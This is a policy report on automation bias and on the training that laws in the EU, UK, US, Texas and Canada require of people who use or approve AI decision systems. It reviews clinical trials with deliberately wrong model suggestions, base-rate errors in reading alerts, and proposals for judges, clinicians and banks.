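The course clearly did not make these doctors immune to wrong suggestions, but that is not enough to show that training is useless. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it neither estimates the effect of the course nor shows that the course was ineffective. In the cases with wrong suggestions, the course improved the doctors' accuracy by 17 percentage points if untrained doctors would have been right 45% of the time, and not at all if they would have been right 62% of the time.

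*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026) reports the latest trial. The researchers gave 72 trained doctors six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases again contained deliberate errors. To take part, doctors needed at least ten hours of structured training on a language model, including practice in evaluating its output, according to the registration listed by DecenTrialz.

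One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a rating of each suggestion, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour and averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families. Qazi and colleagues found that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be small.

Both groups were trained again, so this is evidence about the cues. It also suggests that the training left many errors uncaught, since otherwise the cues would have helped little. The researchers tested the two cues together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. The errors may also have been easier for the traffic light to flag than those in a hospital would be. The researchers planted them in ChatGPT's suggestions, and other models had a fair chance of detecting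 them. Those models might be more likely to make the same mistake if ChatGPT made it on its own.

### Does professional experience protect people?

Years of practice might protect doctors from bad advice even if a 20-hour course does not. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment that Sánchez describes in detail. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

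| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 points among the most experienced readers and 60 points among the least experienced. Long experience reduced the effect, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those images wrong. The gap between inexperienced and moderately experienced readers was small, which makes it less likely that a short course would give the same protection. The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in clinics, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in real systems, and no patient depended on the answer.

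A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a course that teaches people to question what a system flags may not help them with the cases it doesn't flag.

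Part of the problem may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If people tend to follow confident advice from any source, teaching them how developers split their data would not address the cause. Practice in making a diagnosis before seeing anyone else's might work better.

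Skill gained through experience can also decline. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors began using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after they got it, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without it. Sánchez warns that a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the software did cause the decline, using a model could slowly reduce the skill that people need to catch its mistakes.

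AI support can still help doctors. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that advice helps most where a doctor can check it easily. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this hypothesis. If it is right, the need for training depends heavily on the kind of output people receive.

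### Errors that experience does not correct

Doctors can practise for years without learning how often an alert is wrong. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis model routinely without recognising how poorly it performed, which Sánchez explains by the fact that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time. A single false alarm looks like bad luck, and only somebody who counts the alerts and follows up the patients can see how many are false.

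The mistake is easier to make with percentages. In the outside test described earlier, the model caught a third of sepsis cases and had a specificity of 83%, meaning it raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. A nurse who hears "83%" could easily conclude that an alert is right about four times in five, which is the same base-rate error as in the benefits office.

A simple remedy is to turn the percentages into counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies, as in the example of the 10,000 claimants. The published figures imply that in 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 patients have sepsis. The model catches about 22 of them and also raises an alert for about 159 of the 934 patients who don't have sepsis. Of the 181 alerts, 22 are right, or 12%.

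The counts show the 934 patients without sepsis, who account for most of the alerts. The nurse can also see that the answer depends on how common sepsis is. On a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 have it, the same model would raise 66 correct alerts and 136 false ones, so about a third of the alerts would be right.

This is unusually easy to teach and test because it has one method and one correct answer. It is also useful on the job, unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A nurse who learns that 12% of alerts are right knows to look at the patient before ordering treatment, but she needs medical knowledge to pick out the 22 correct alerts from the 181. A lesson on natural frequencies can therefore correct how much weight people give to alerts in general, but it can't teach the skill that the Lahore trials tested with planted errors.

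### The missing trial

None of the experiments above randomly assigned working professionals to take a course or not, then measured how they handled a mixture of right and wrong advice. The Lahore researchers could have done this just by choosing the groups before the course instead of after it, and teaching the second group once the trial was over.

Such a trial would have to score cases with sound advice separately from cases with wrong advice. Doctors who left the course rejecting all advice would do well when it was wrong and badly when it was sound, and an average score could hide this. A third group might spend the same number of hours studying diagnosis, to test whether knowledge of the model or knowledge of medicine protects doctors better. The trial should also ask doctors how sure they are of each answer, in case a course raises their confidence more than their skill. The ORIGen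 workshop slides warn that unjustified self-confidence leads people to reject good advice.

It would also have to be much bigger. Suppose untrained doctors are right in 62% of cases with wrong advice and a course would raise this to 72%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 340 such cases in each group if every answer were independent. But answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. With three wrong suggestions per doctor and a modest correlation of 0.2 between each doctor's answers, they would need about 480 cases, or 160 doctors, in each group. The trial with the 20-hour course had 44 doctors in total.

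A more realistic trial would take even more work. Half of the suggestions in the Lahore trials were wrong, so an alert doctor had good reason to become wary partway through. If only one in ten were wrong, each doctor would need about 30 cases to see three errors. The researchers should also test people again after six months, since a legal duty would be of little use if its effect wore off in weeks.

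Some of the teaching material already exists. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with a built-in chatbot. A medical school could randomly assign students to hear the lecture before or after the exercise, at almost no extra cost.

Nearly all of these experiments measured whether people followed advice in single cases, but an approver has to judge the test evidence before buying. A trial of that skill is missing. Researchers could give managers the sales documents for a fictional product, with one fault planted in the testing they describe. For example, the supplier might have used the test data to choose between versions, or tested on equal numbers of honest and fraudulent claims. The researchers would then record whether the managers noticed the fault, what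 they asked the supplier, and whether they approved the purchase.

If 30% of untrained managers and 50% of trained ones would spot the fault, a trial would need about 90 managers in each group to detect the difference. It would take each manager only an afternoon. The result would not show whether managers still ask the questions that expose such faults months later, when they have a budget to spend by the end of the year and a minister waiting for an announcement.

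## What do existing laws require people to know?

The European Union, Texas, the US government and Canada already require some kind of training for people who work with AI. Under European and British data protection law, it also matters whether a competent person reviewed an automated decision. The rules differ in whom they cover and whether anyone checks what people have learned.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

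Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies to every organisation that provides or uses an AI system, however small the risk. The version adopted in 2024 required these organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and anyone else operating a system on their behalf had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The organisations had to consider what each person already knew, where they would use the system, and on whom.

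The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The director could hardly make an informed decision about the fraud model without asking how the supplier tested it. The definition does not mention testing, although the same article defines testing data.

The duty took effect in February 2025. The European Commission interpreted it modestly in *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers published that year. Employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, according to Burges Salmon's *AI literacy European Commission publishes FAQ*. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* explains that they did not need to issue certificates either, because internal records of training were enough. But the Commission warned that asking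 staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, and it wanted even people who use AI to write advertisements to learn that such tools make things up.

Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the mandatory AI literacy duty. Instead, the Commission and national governments would have encouraged employers to train people. The final compromise kept a duty, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls an "obligation of means", meaning that organisations must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows a new sentence under which nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

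Legislators justified the change in recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on the grounds that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They also wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. The point about small companies is reasonable, since a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus has little need for a training programme. The point about priorities is weaker, because companies that already treat literacy as a priority would have found the old duty easy to meet, and the others have now lost a reason to make it one.

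*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information website, somewhat overstates the change when it describes the amendment as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The old duty already required only an organisation's best efforts. The bigger loss is the standard of a "sufficient level". Under the old text, an inspector could have argued that a claims office whose staff misread every flag had not reached that level, but the new text sets no level.

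The stricter version of Article 4 applied for almost eighteen months but was replaced before anyone could enforce it. According to the Commission's answers, enforcement was to begin on 3 August 2026, a week after the softer text took effect. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4, which leaves national authorities with non-financial powers. None of the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds a fine.

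Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, takes the new duty to mean that organisations should document their training and awareness programmes without certifying anyone's competence. The director could probably comply by arranging a talk on what the fraud model does and how it can go wrong, and keeping the attendance list. Neither she nor her officers would have to know whether the supplier's 90% came from claims also used to build the model.

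### Overseers of high-risk systems

The Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include certain uses in employment, education and policing listed in its Annex III. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postponed the rules for AI in products already covered by safety laws, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess systems were not ready.

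If the fraud model counts as high-risk, its supplier will have to send instructions that state its accuracy, the metric used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data sets, but only "when appropriate". A supplier could try to use that phrase to justify leaving out the fact that half of its test claims were fraudulent.

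Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to deliver the system in a form that enables its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together these articles come close to requiring machine-learning literacy of overseers. The Act does not define "necessary" competence, but it presumably means whatever an overseer needs for the tasks in Article 14. An officer who believes that a flag is 90% certain, when it is right 8.3% of the time, can't interpret it correctly and so lacks the necessary competence. A regulator could make that argument, but not in an enforcement case about an Annex III system before December 2027. The penalties would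 be higher than under Article 4. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is more, for breaching the deployer's duties in Article 26, though each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

The argument is weaker for people who approve these systems. When the director signs the contract, she isn't overseeing the system in use, so Article 26(2) does not apply to her. Article 27 is more relevant because it requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Somebody in her office would have to describe which groups the model could harm, taking into account the supplier's information. But Article 27 does not require that person to have any particular competence, and in similar cases the office may rely on an assessment the supplier has already done.

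For systems that identify people from their faces, the Act also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, even though these authorities' mistakes can put someone in jail. Even without an exemption, two officers comparing the same pair of photographs may both mistake a lookalike for the right person. A separate rule for searches of stored images forbids the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based on the match alone, which would have helped Robert Williams more than having a second person check the match.

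### Annual courses in Texas

Texas requires individuals to take a course, whether or not they use AI. The requirement comes from House Bill 3512, *An Act relating to artificial intelligence training programs*, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The House first passed it 147 to 1, and the Senate passed it 31 to 0.

Texas requires state employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties, and all elected and appointed officers of state agencies, to complete a certified AI training programme every year. Local government employees and officials must do so only if they meet the same computer-use threshold and have access to a government computer system or database. In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator must take the course annually, and the district decides for everyone else. County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, adds that part-time staff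 who meet the threshold must also take the course, and that having a dedicated AI officer does not exempt a county.

The state's Department of Information Resources certifies at least five AI programmes a year. Each must focus on how AI could be used in a state employee's job and must teach best practices for "literacy in deploying and operating" it. The Act requires these programmes to be as long as the certified cybersecurity ones. The requirements allow a programme to teach base rates but don't oblige it to.

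The Act requires checks on whether people have completed the training, but it does not require anyone to pass an exam. Local governments must report who has completed the training by 31 August each year and carry out periodic audits, while state agencies certify their compliance in their strategic plans.

A local government that applies for a criminal justice grant must certify that it has met the training requirements. If the state finds that it has not, the government must repay an amount equal to the whole grant and can't receive another for two years. Suppose a county has a $300,000 grant, and 20 of its 400 eligible employees miss the course. The Act does not say how many absences amount to non-compliance, but if 20 is enough, the county must repay the full $300,000. The penalty therefore gives counties a strong reason to get every eligible employee through a course, but not to choose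 a good one.

Texas's quarter rule is a poor guide to who needs the knowledge. A clerk who types minutes all day must take the training, but a county commissioner who spends a fifth of her working time at a computer is exempt, even if she votes on whether to buy a face-recognition system. Still, Texas covers many officials with approval power whom Article 26(2) of the AI Act would leave out, including the head of every state agency.

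### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, sets the rules for how they use AI. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires "minimum risk management practices" for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that many uses qualify, including fraud detection in government services, identification of criminal suspects, risk scores for bail and sentencing, and patient diagnosis.

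A federal official in the director's position would have to do much more. Before using the model, the official's agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor will not share the model or its data, the agency can run its own cases through the service, or give the vendor a set of cases and collect the results. With the second method, the vendor has the test cases, so the agency can't safely reuse them.

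The agency must also write an impact assessment that summarises the data used to design, train, test and operate the system and explains why they are suitable for its purpose. An agency reviewer who took no part in the development looks for gaps, and the comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who must sign. An official who does not understand the data summary can still sign, although OMB says elsewhere in the memorandum that the officials who accept risk should be "trained and accountable".

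M-25-21 requires agencies to give front-line users periodic training, assessment and oversight, so that they can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. This fits the experiments described earlier, in which the clearest success came from practice with one model. M-25-21 is unusual in requiring agencies to assess operators as well as train them, but OMB does not say what operators should be able to do.

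An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, which is a serious consequence if anyone enforces it. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not rely on it directly to challenge a decision. It exempts intelligence agencies from these practices, and it does not cover software that follows only rules people have written, such as a federal equivalent of Michigan's MiDAS.

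Covered systems can also be excused from its requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver annually and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, though agencies should still follow the practices where practicable.

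In 2026, federal officials made it easier to avoid these duties without a waiver. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office, OPM, told agencies in August that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact, even when the AI evaluates applicants. In OPM's view, the output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM wanted to encourage agencies that it thought had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could strongly affect who gets a job, by recommending or summarising candidates, without any of the safeguards.

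OPM's reasoning relies on the official being able to review a recommendation independently. The mammogram experiment and the trials in Pakistan suggest that trained professionals often fail to do this after seeing a wrong suggestion. The exemption also removes the duty to train and assess the official, so agencies can assume the official has this skill and skip the training meant to teach it. The same reasoning would not easily cover the fraud model, because a flag delays a payment before anybody has reviewed the claim.

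The Department of Homeland Security has gone further in a revised directive that took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including bans on certain uses. Critics say waivers have no independent review, public notice or expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's own conditions for waivers should continue to apply to high-impact systems. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict.

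OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) also gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require the vendors they buy language models from to follow a set of principles about bias, and to set up a way for users to report outputs that violate them. Users would need to recognise a biased answer to report it, but would not need to know how the vendor tested the model.

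### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada has had rules on automated decision-making for its federal departments since 2019. According to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, departments rate a system's risk from one to four and must get a peer review before using any system rated two or higher. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, qualified experts carry out the review, and the department must publish it, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says the experts can come from government, universities, civil society groups or outside companies.

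Along with the review, the version of the directive published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) required adequate employee training in the "design, function, and implementation" of the system. No other rule described here requires front-line staff to learn how a system was designed. Training on design could cover how the developer chose and tested a model, but a department could also satisfy the requirement with a diagram of how applications move through the software.

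Training requirements increase with risk. According to the Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, staff using a level-three system must have documentation and complete courses. At level four, the courses must recur and the department must be able to verify that staff have completed them, which, as in Texas, is a check on attendance. Some of these details may have changed, because officials planned to publish the results of a fourth review of the directive in late spring 2025, according to the GCcollab wiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

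For the benefits office, the published review would probably matter more than the courses. If the reviewers found that the supplier had used its test claims to choose the model, the director would read about it in plain language, and a journalist or a claimant's lawyer could too.

### Meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Organisations can avoid the restriction by having a person make the final decision. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that this person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that they must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

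An officer who had to confirm all 1,080 flags from the earlier example in an eight-hour day would have less than 27 seconds for each. Her review would not be meaningful, however much she knew about machine learning. Review might also not be meaningful if an officer had a whole morning for each flag but always agreed with the model because she thought it was right nine times in ten.

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. New Articles 22A to 22D replaced it on 5 February 2026 and made it easier for organisations to make fully automated decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making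 Guidance*. The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation.

Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO's recruitment advice expects employers to ensure that a person can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. Otherwise, the decision counts as automated, and an employer without adequate safeguards risks enforcement action and fines. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO acknowledged evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

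These rules don't require anyone to learn anything. Like OPM's memo, they give an organisation a reason to claim that a capable person reviews the machine's output before a decision is made, since the claim frees it from other duties. An office could gather evidence for the claim cheaply by planting some wrong flags among the real ones and counting how many its officers reject, as a study in Lahore did with doctors.

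### Does any rule require people to understand test data?

| Rule | Who needs the knowledge | What they need to know | How anyone checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who operate AI | General AI literacy, with no set level | Authorities can look at the measures taken | No fine set in the Act |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk systems | The system's limits, automation bias, how to interpret and override output | Authorities can inspect, for Annex III uses from December 2027 | Fines |
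| Texas HB 3512 | Many public employees and officials | How AI could be used in their jobs, and best practices | Completion reports and audits | Local governments repay criminal justice grants |
| US M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | How to interpret and act on the output and manage risks | Agencies assess operators and report to OMB | The agency must stop using the system |
| Canada's directive | Employees who work with automated decision systems | Design, function and implementation | Proof of completion at the highest risk level | Left to the Treasury Board |
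| GDPR and UK GDPR | People who review automated decisions | Enough to change a decision for good reason | Data protection regulators can investigate | Restrictions or safeguards apply, with possible fines |

None of these laws expressly requires any individual to understand what test data are. Where lawmakers and officials mention test data, they require or encourage an organisation to document something or carry out a check. The AI Act may require the supplier to describe the data sets in its instructions, and a US agency must summarise them in its impact assessment. Either document would give a knowledgeable director something to question, but she could lawfully leave it unread.

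OMB comes closest, in the part of M-25-21 about buying AI. It encourages agencies, where practicable, to check for overfitting to known test data and to make sure that vendors do not train their systems on that data. This nearly covers the first of the six questions about a test result, but a vendor can also misuse test data by using it to choose between versions. OMB's guidance here is only a recommendation, and it applies to agencies rather than to particular officials. Its footnote warns against training on "validation data", as though that were the same as test data, so officials who relied on it could ask a vendor about the wrong data set.

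The rules for front-line users imply that they should know something about testing. Users can't interpret a flag correctly without a rough idea of how many flags are wrong, so Articles 14 and 26(2) and the US training requirement should lead to training on base rates. The rules less clearly imply that users should know how many cases an accuracy figure is based on, or whether information leaked into the test. Approvers need to know both, but apart from the Texas courses and OMB's general reference to trained officials, the rules don't cover what approvers themselves must know.

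Existing laws cover reviewers even less. A court that uses AI is a deployer under the AI Act, so Article 4 applies to its staff. But a tribunal judge who hears a claimant's appeal against the benefits office isn't using the office's fraud model, and has no duty under the Act to know what the model's accuracy figure means. In Texas, a county judge might have to take the annual course, but only if he spends enough hours at a computer.

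## What stricter requirements have been proposed, and what do older professional rules show?

Lawyers, doctors and advocacy groups have proposed rules that would require more of individuals than current laws do. The least demanding is a list of questions that judges should be able to answer, and the most demanding involves sworn forms about a model's data. Few of the proposals explain how to check what people have learned, or what would happen to those who haven't learned it. Older rules for radiologists, breath-test operators, banks and actuaries offer some answers.

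### Proposals for judges and lawyers

Baker and Hobart demand the least, since no judge has to read their guide. They think judges should be able to answer four sets of questions about any AI system in a case:

- Is the system doing the job its developers designed it for?
- Does the judge or jury deciding the facts understand its strengths, limits and risks?
- Is its output reliable and relevant enough to admit as evidence?
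- Did a person or an algorithm make the decision, and does the record allow an appeal?

They leave the detail to expert witnesses, partly because methods change so fast that detailed accounts soon go out of date. That is a good reason not to teach judges to code, but a weaker reason not to teach them what a clean test is. In one passage, Baker and Hobart correctly describe leakage as an overlap between training and test data. In another, they describe it as using the system on data it was trained on, which would not inflate the test score. A judge who remembered only the second description could ask whether the defendant's own record was in the training data, hear an honest "no", and never ask about the test.

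John Browning, a jurist in residence at Faulkner University's law school, wants all states to impose a "mandatory duty of tech competence" on judges. In Government Technology's *How Do — and Should — Judges Stay Up to Date on Technology?*, he says that judges should be "conversant" with technology without becoming experts. States could read this duty into judges' existing ethical obligations, or reserve hours of continuing education for technology, as some already do for domestic violence. The rules for lawyers offer a model. By 2020, 38 states had set a duty of technological competence for lawyers, though only Florida, North Carolina and New York specified a number of hours.

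When the article appeared, David Slayton of the National Center for State Courts knew of no state that required judges to spend a set number of hours on technology. Five states required no continuing education for judges. A federal institute offered a free five-day course on digital evidence, but it could reach only 120 judges that year, in five sessions of 24. Slayton said that many judges would have no idea what a case about machine learning meant. He added that an expert witness can explain the technology but does not write the ruling.

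Jeff Schrade, who runs education for Arizona's courts, argues against detailed requirements. He says they often become ineffective or counterproductive over time, judges often know best what training they need, and tracking compliance can be prohibitively expensive. His first objection is a strong one for courses on particular products, but it is weak for a lesson on base rates, because the arithmetic that reduced the benefits office's 90% to 8.3% will not change. The second is hard to reconcile with Slayton's remark, since a judge who has never heard of machine learning is unlikely to choose a course on it. The cost of tracking is a real problem, and it grows with the number of people covered and the frequency of renewal.

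The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, is more specific about what people should learn. Under its *Requirement 6*, judges, lawyers and court staff who use risk scores in criminal cases would have regular training in the tool's limits and error rates, how to interpret a score, and how to challenge one. The training would probably include confidence intervals. Clerks who enter people's details would learn to do so correctly, because typing errors distort scores.

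Suppose a tool rates 150 defendants as high risk and the police later rearrest 60 of them, or 40%. A judge who had taken such a course would know that most of them were not rearrested, and that the true rearrest rate for this rating could easily be anywhere from about 32% to 48%.

The Partnership's proposal is close to machine-learning literacy for people who use a single tool, though it does not mention how the developer divided the data. It requires users to "attend trainings" but not to pass anything. The Partnership also says that researchers need to learn more about how these tools influence decisions before they can determine which training works. Several experiments on training found little or no benefit, which is consistent with that caution.

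### Sworn forms about the data

Legal scholar Mark Shope's proposal deals most directly with test data. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers and judges should know the benefits and risks of technology relevant to their work. Shope (2021), in *Lawyer and Judicial Competency in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, reads this as a duty to understand any AI tool they use. He argues that a judge who relies on a biased risk tool could by extension be acting with bias. He wants judges and lawyers to understand how developers build a model, and his account of that process covers the separate uses of training, validation and test data and the rule that test data must be unseen.

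Lawyers and judges can't understand a tool if its developer reveals nothing about it. Shope would therefore require forms for every AI tool that a judge or lawyer uses, or that anyone uses in court proceedings. One form would describe the model, and a separate form would describe each data set used to train, test or evaluate it. Judges and lawyers would submit the forms or keep them on file for an audit. If a party used a form in court, a representative would have to sign it under penalty of perjury. The forms would have to use language simple enough for a layperson who is competent with technology.

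The data-set form has more than 60 items. A model with separate training, validation and test data would need three copies, about 200 items in all, plus the form for the model itself. One item on each copy is a description of any recommended split of the data and the reasons for it. Others cover things the benefits director would want to know, such as the number of cases, how the cases were labeled, whether any are duplicates, and whether the sample represents a larger population.

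Even so, a developer could fill in every item truthfully and hide the most common fault. She could describe a sensible split into 800, 100 and 100 cases without mentioning that she had tested eight versions and kept the best result. The form would need one more question, about how many versions she had scored on the test data. One page of well-chosen questions might be more useful than 200 items, because a busy judge might read it.

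Shope's forms would also put pressure on suppliers. The company behind COMPAS, the secret risk tool in the *Loomis* case, would have had to describe its model and data or lose the courts as customers. But a judge could comply by filing forms she had never read. The benefit would then come mainly from defence lawyers reading the forms and questioning whoever had signed them.

### Different levels for different clinicians

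*From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of skill for doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers who use language models. The first level, for everyone, includes writing clear instructions, supervising AI agents, checking individual outputs against the patient's record, protecting privacy, and telling patients when staff have used AI. The second is for a smaller group of "superusers" who can judge whether a system is reliable overall. The third is for clinicians who lead AI governance, and it includes demanding tests at other hospitals and on later patients before a model goes into use.

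Each level includes behaviour that an examiner could observe. At the first level, a clinician finds and corrects an invented reference or a wrong dose in a draft. At the second, she reads a confusion matrix, a table that counts a model's correct and incorrect answers of each kind, and decides whether the model misses too many cases for a particular group of patients. At the third, she oversees the monitoring of a model and makes sure staff withdraw it if its performance falls. Cao and colleagues suggest assessing some of these skills in simulated clinical encounters, which medical schools already use for other skills.

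They reserve the upper two levels for a few people to limit the burden on staff, and say that hospitals should provide the time and support for the training. This is reasonable, but sensitivity and specificity belong to the second level, so a ward nurse trained only to the first might not learn that 12% of sepsis alerts are correct, although she must respond to them. Clinicians at the first level must also explain the uncertainties of AI-derived information to patients, which is hard to do without any idea of the error rate.

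Cao and colleagues do not name training, validation and test data at any level of their framework. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested it across several hospitals and that passing its assessments would not guarantee better results for patients. The trials of trained doctors in Pakistan are a reason to take that warning seriously.

### Radiologists and breath-test operators

Some professionals already have to qualify before they use particular equipment. Before reading a new type of mammogram, such as a three-dimensional image, a doctor in the United States must have at least eight hours of training in it. The Food and Drug Administration sets this rule under a 1992 law on mammography quality. The rule does not require an exam in the new type of image.

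The doctors who take the eight-hour training have already qualified to read mammograms, so it may be a poor model for a course on AI. They must also read at least 960 examinations every two years and complete continuing education. Clinics must follow up positive mammograms, compare the doctors' readings with biopsy results, and analyse each doctor's outcomes at least once a year. The doctors therefore get regular evidence of how often they are right, which few claims officers do.

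A police officer who gives a breath test for alcohol is closer to a front-line user of machine learning, because the officer can run the machine without understanding its chemistry. Many US states require the operator to hold a permit. In Missouri, a breath test is valid only if licensed medical staff or someone with a permit from the state health department performed it by an approved method. The state issues a different type of permit to people who inspect and maintain the machines. An operator's training can be fairly narrow because someone else is responsible for the machine's accuracy.

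A permit of this kind would have helped little with most of the failures described earlier. The Dutch probation officers could have followed every instruction for OxRec and still received wrong scores, because its formulas were wrong. Missouri addresses such errors through its separate permit for inspectors.

### Banks and actuaries

Banks use models to decide on loans and estimate losses, and their supervisors have long wanted somebody to question those models. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued the current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

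These conditions help to explain some of the earlier cases, though a course could have supplied only the expertise. Ofqual had expertise but was checking its own work. Michael McDonald lacked the standing to stop the cancellation of the humanities grants. Hospital managers had the power to test the sepsis alerts on their own patients but may have lacked the expertise to see why they should.

The guidance covers much of what an approver would want from a supplier. Sound testing can include cases the developer did not use to build the model and cases from a later period. Validation, which here means checking whether a model performs as expected, generally happens before first use. A bank that buys a model should learn about its design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank can have outsiders validate the model.

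However, the Federal Reserve says the guidance is not enforceable and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, and also software that follows fixed rules without statistical or economic theory behind it. A similar rule for government would therefore have covered neither ChatGPT's role in the humanities grants nor Michigan's MiDAS.

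Voluntary guidance may work better for banks than it would for a benefits office. A bank that lends using a bad model loses its own money, whereas most of the harm from a bad fraud model falls on claimants.

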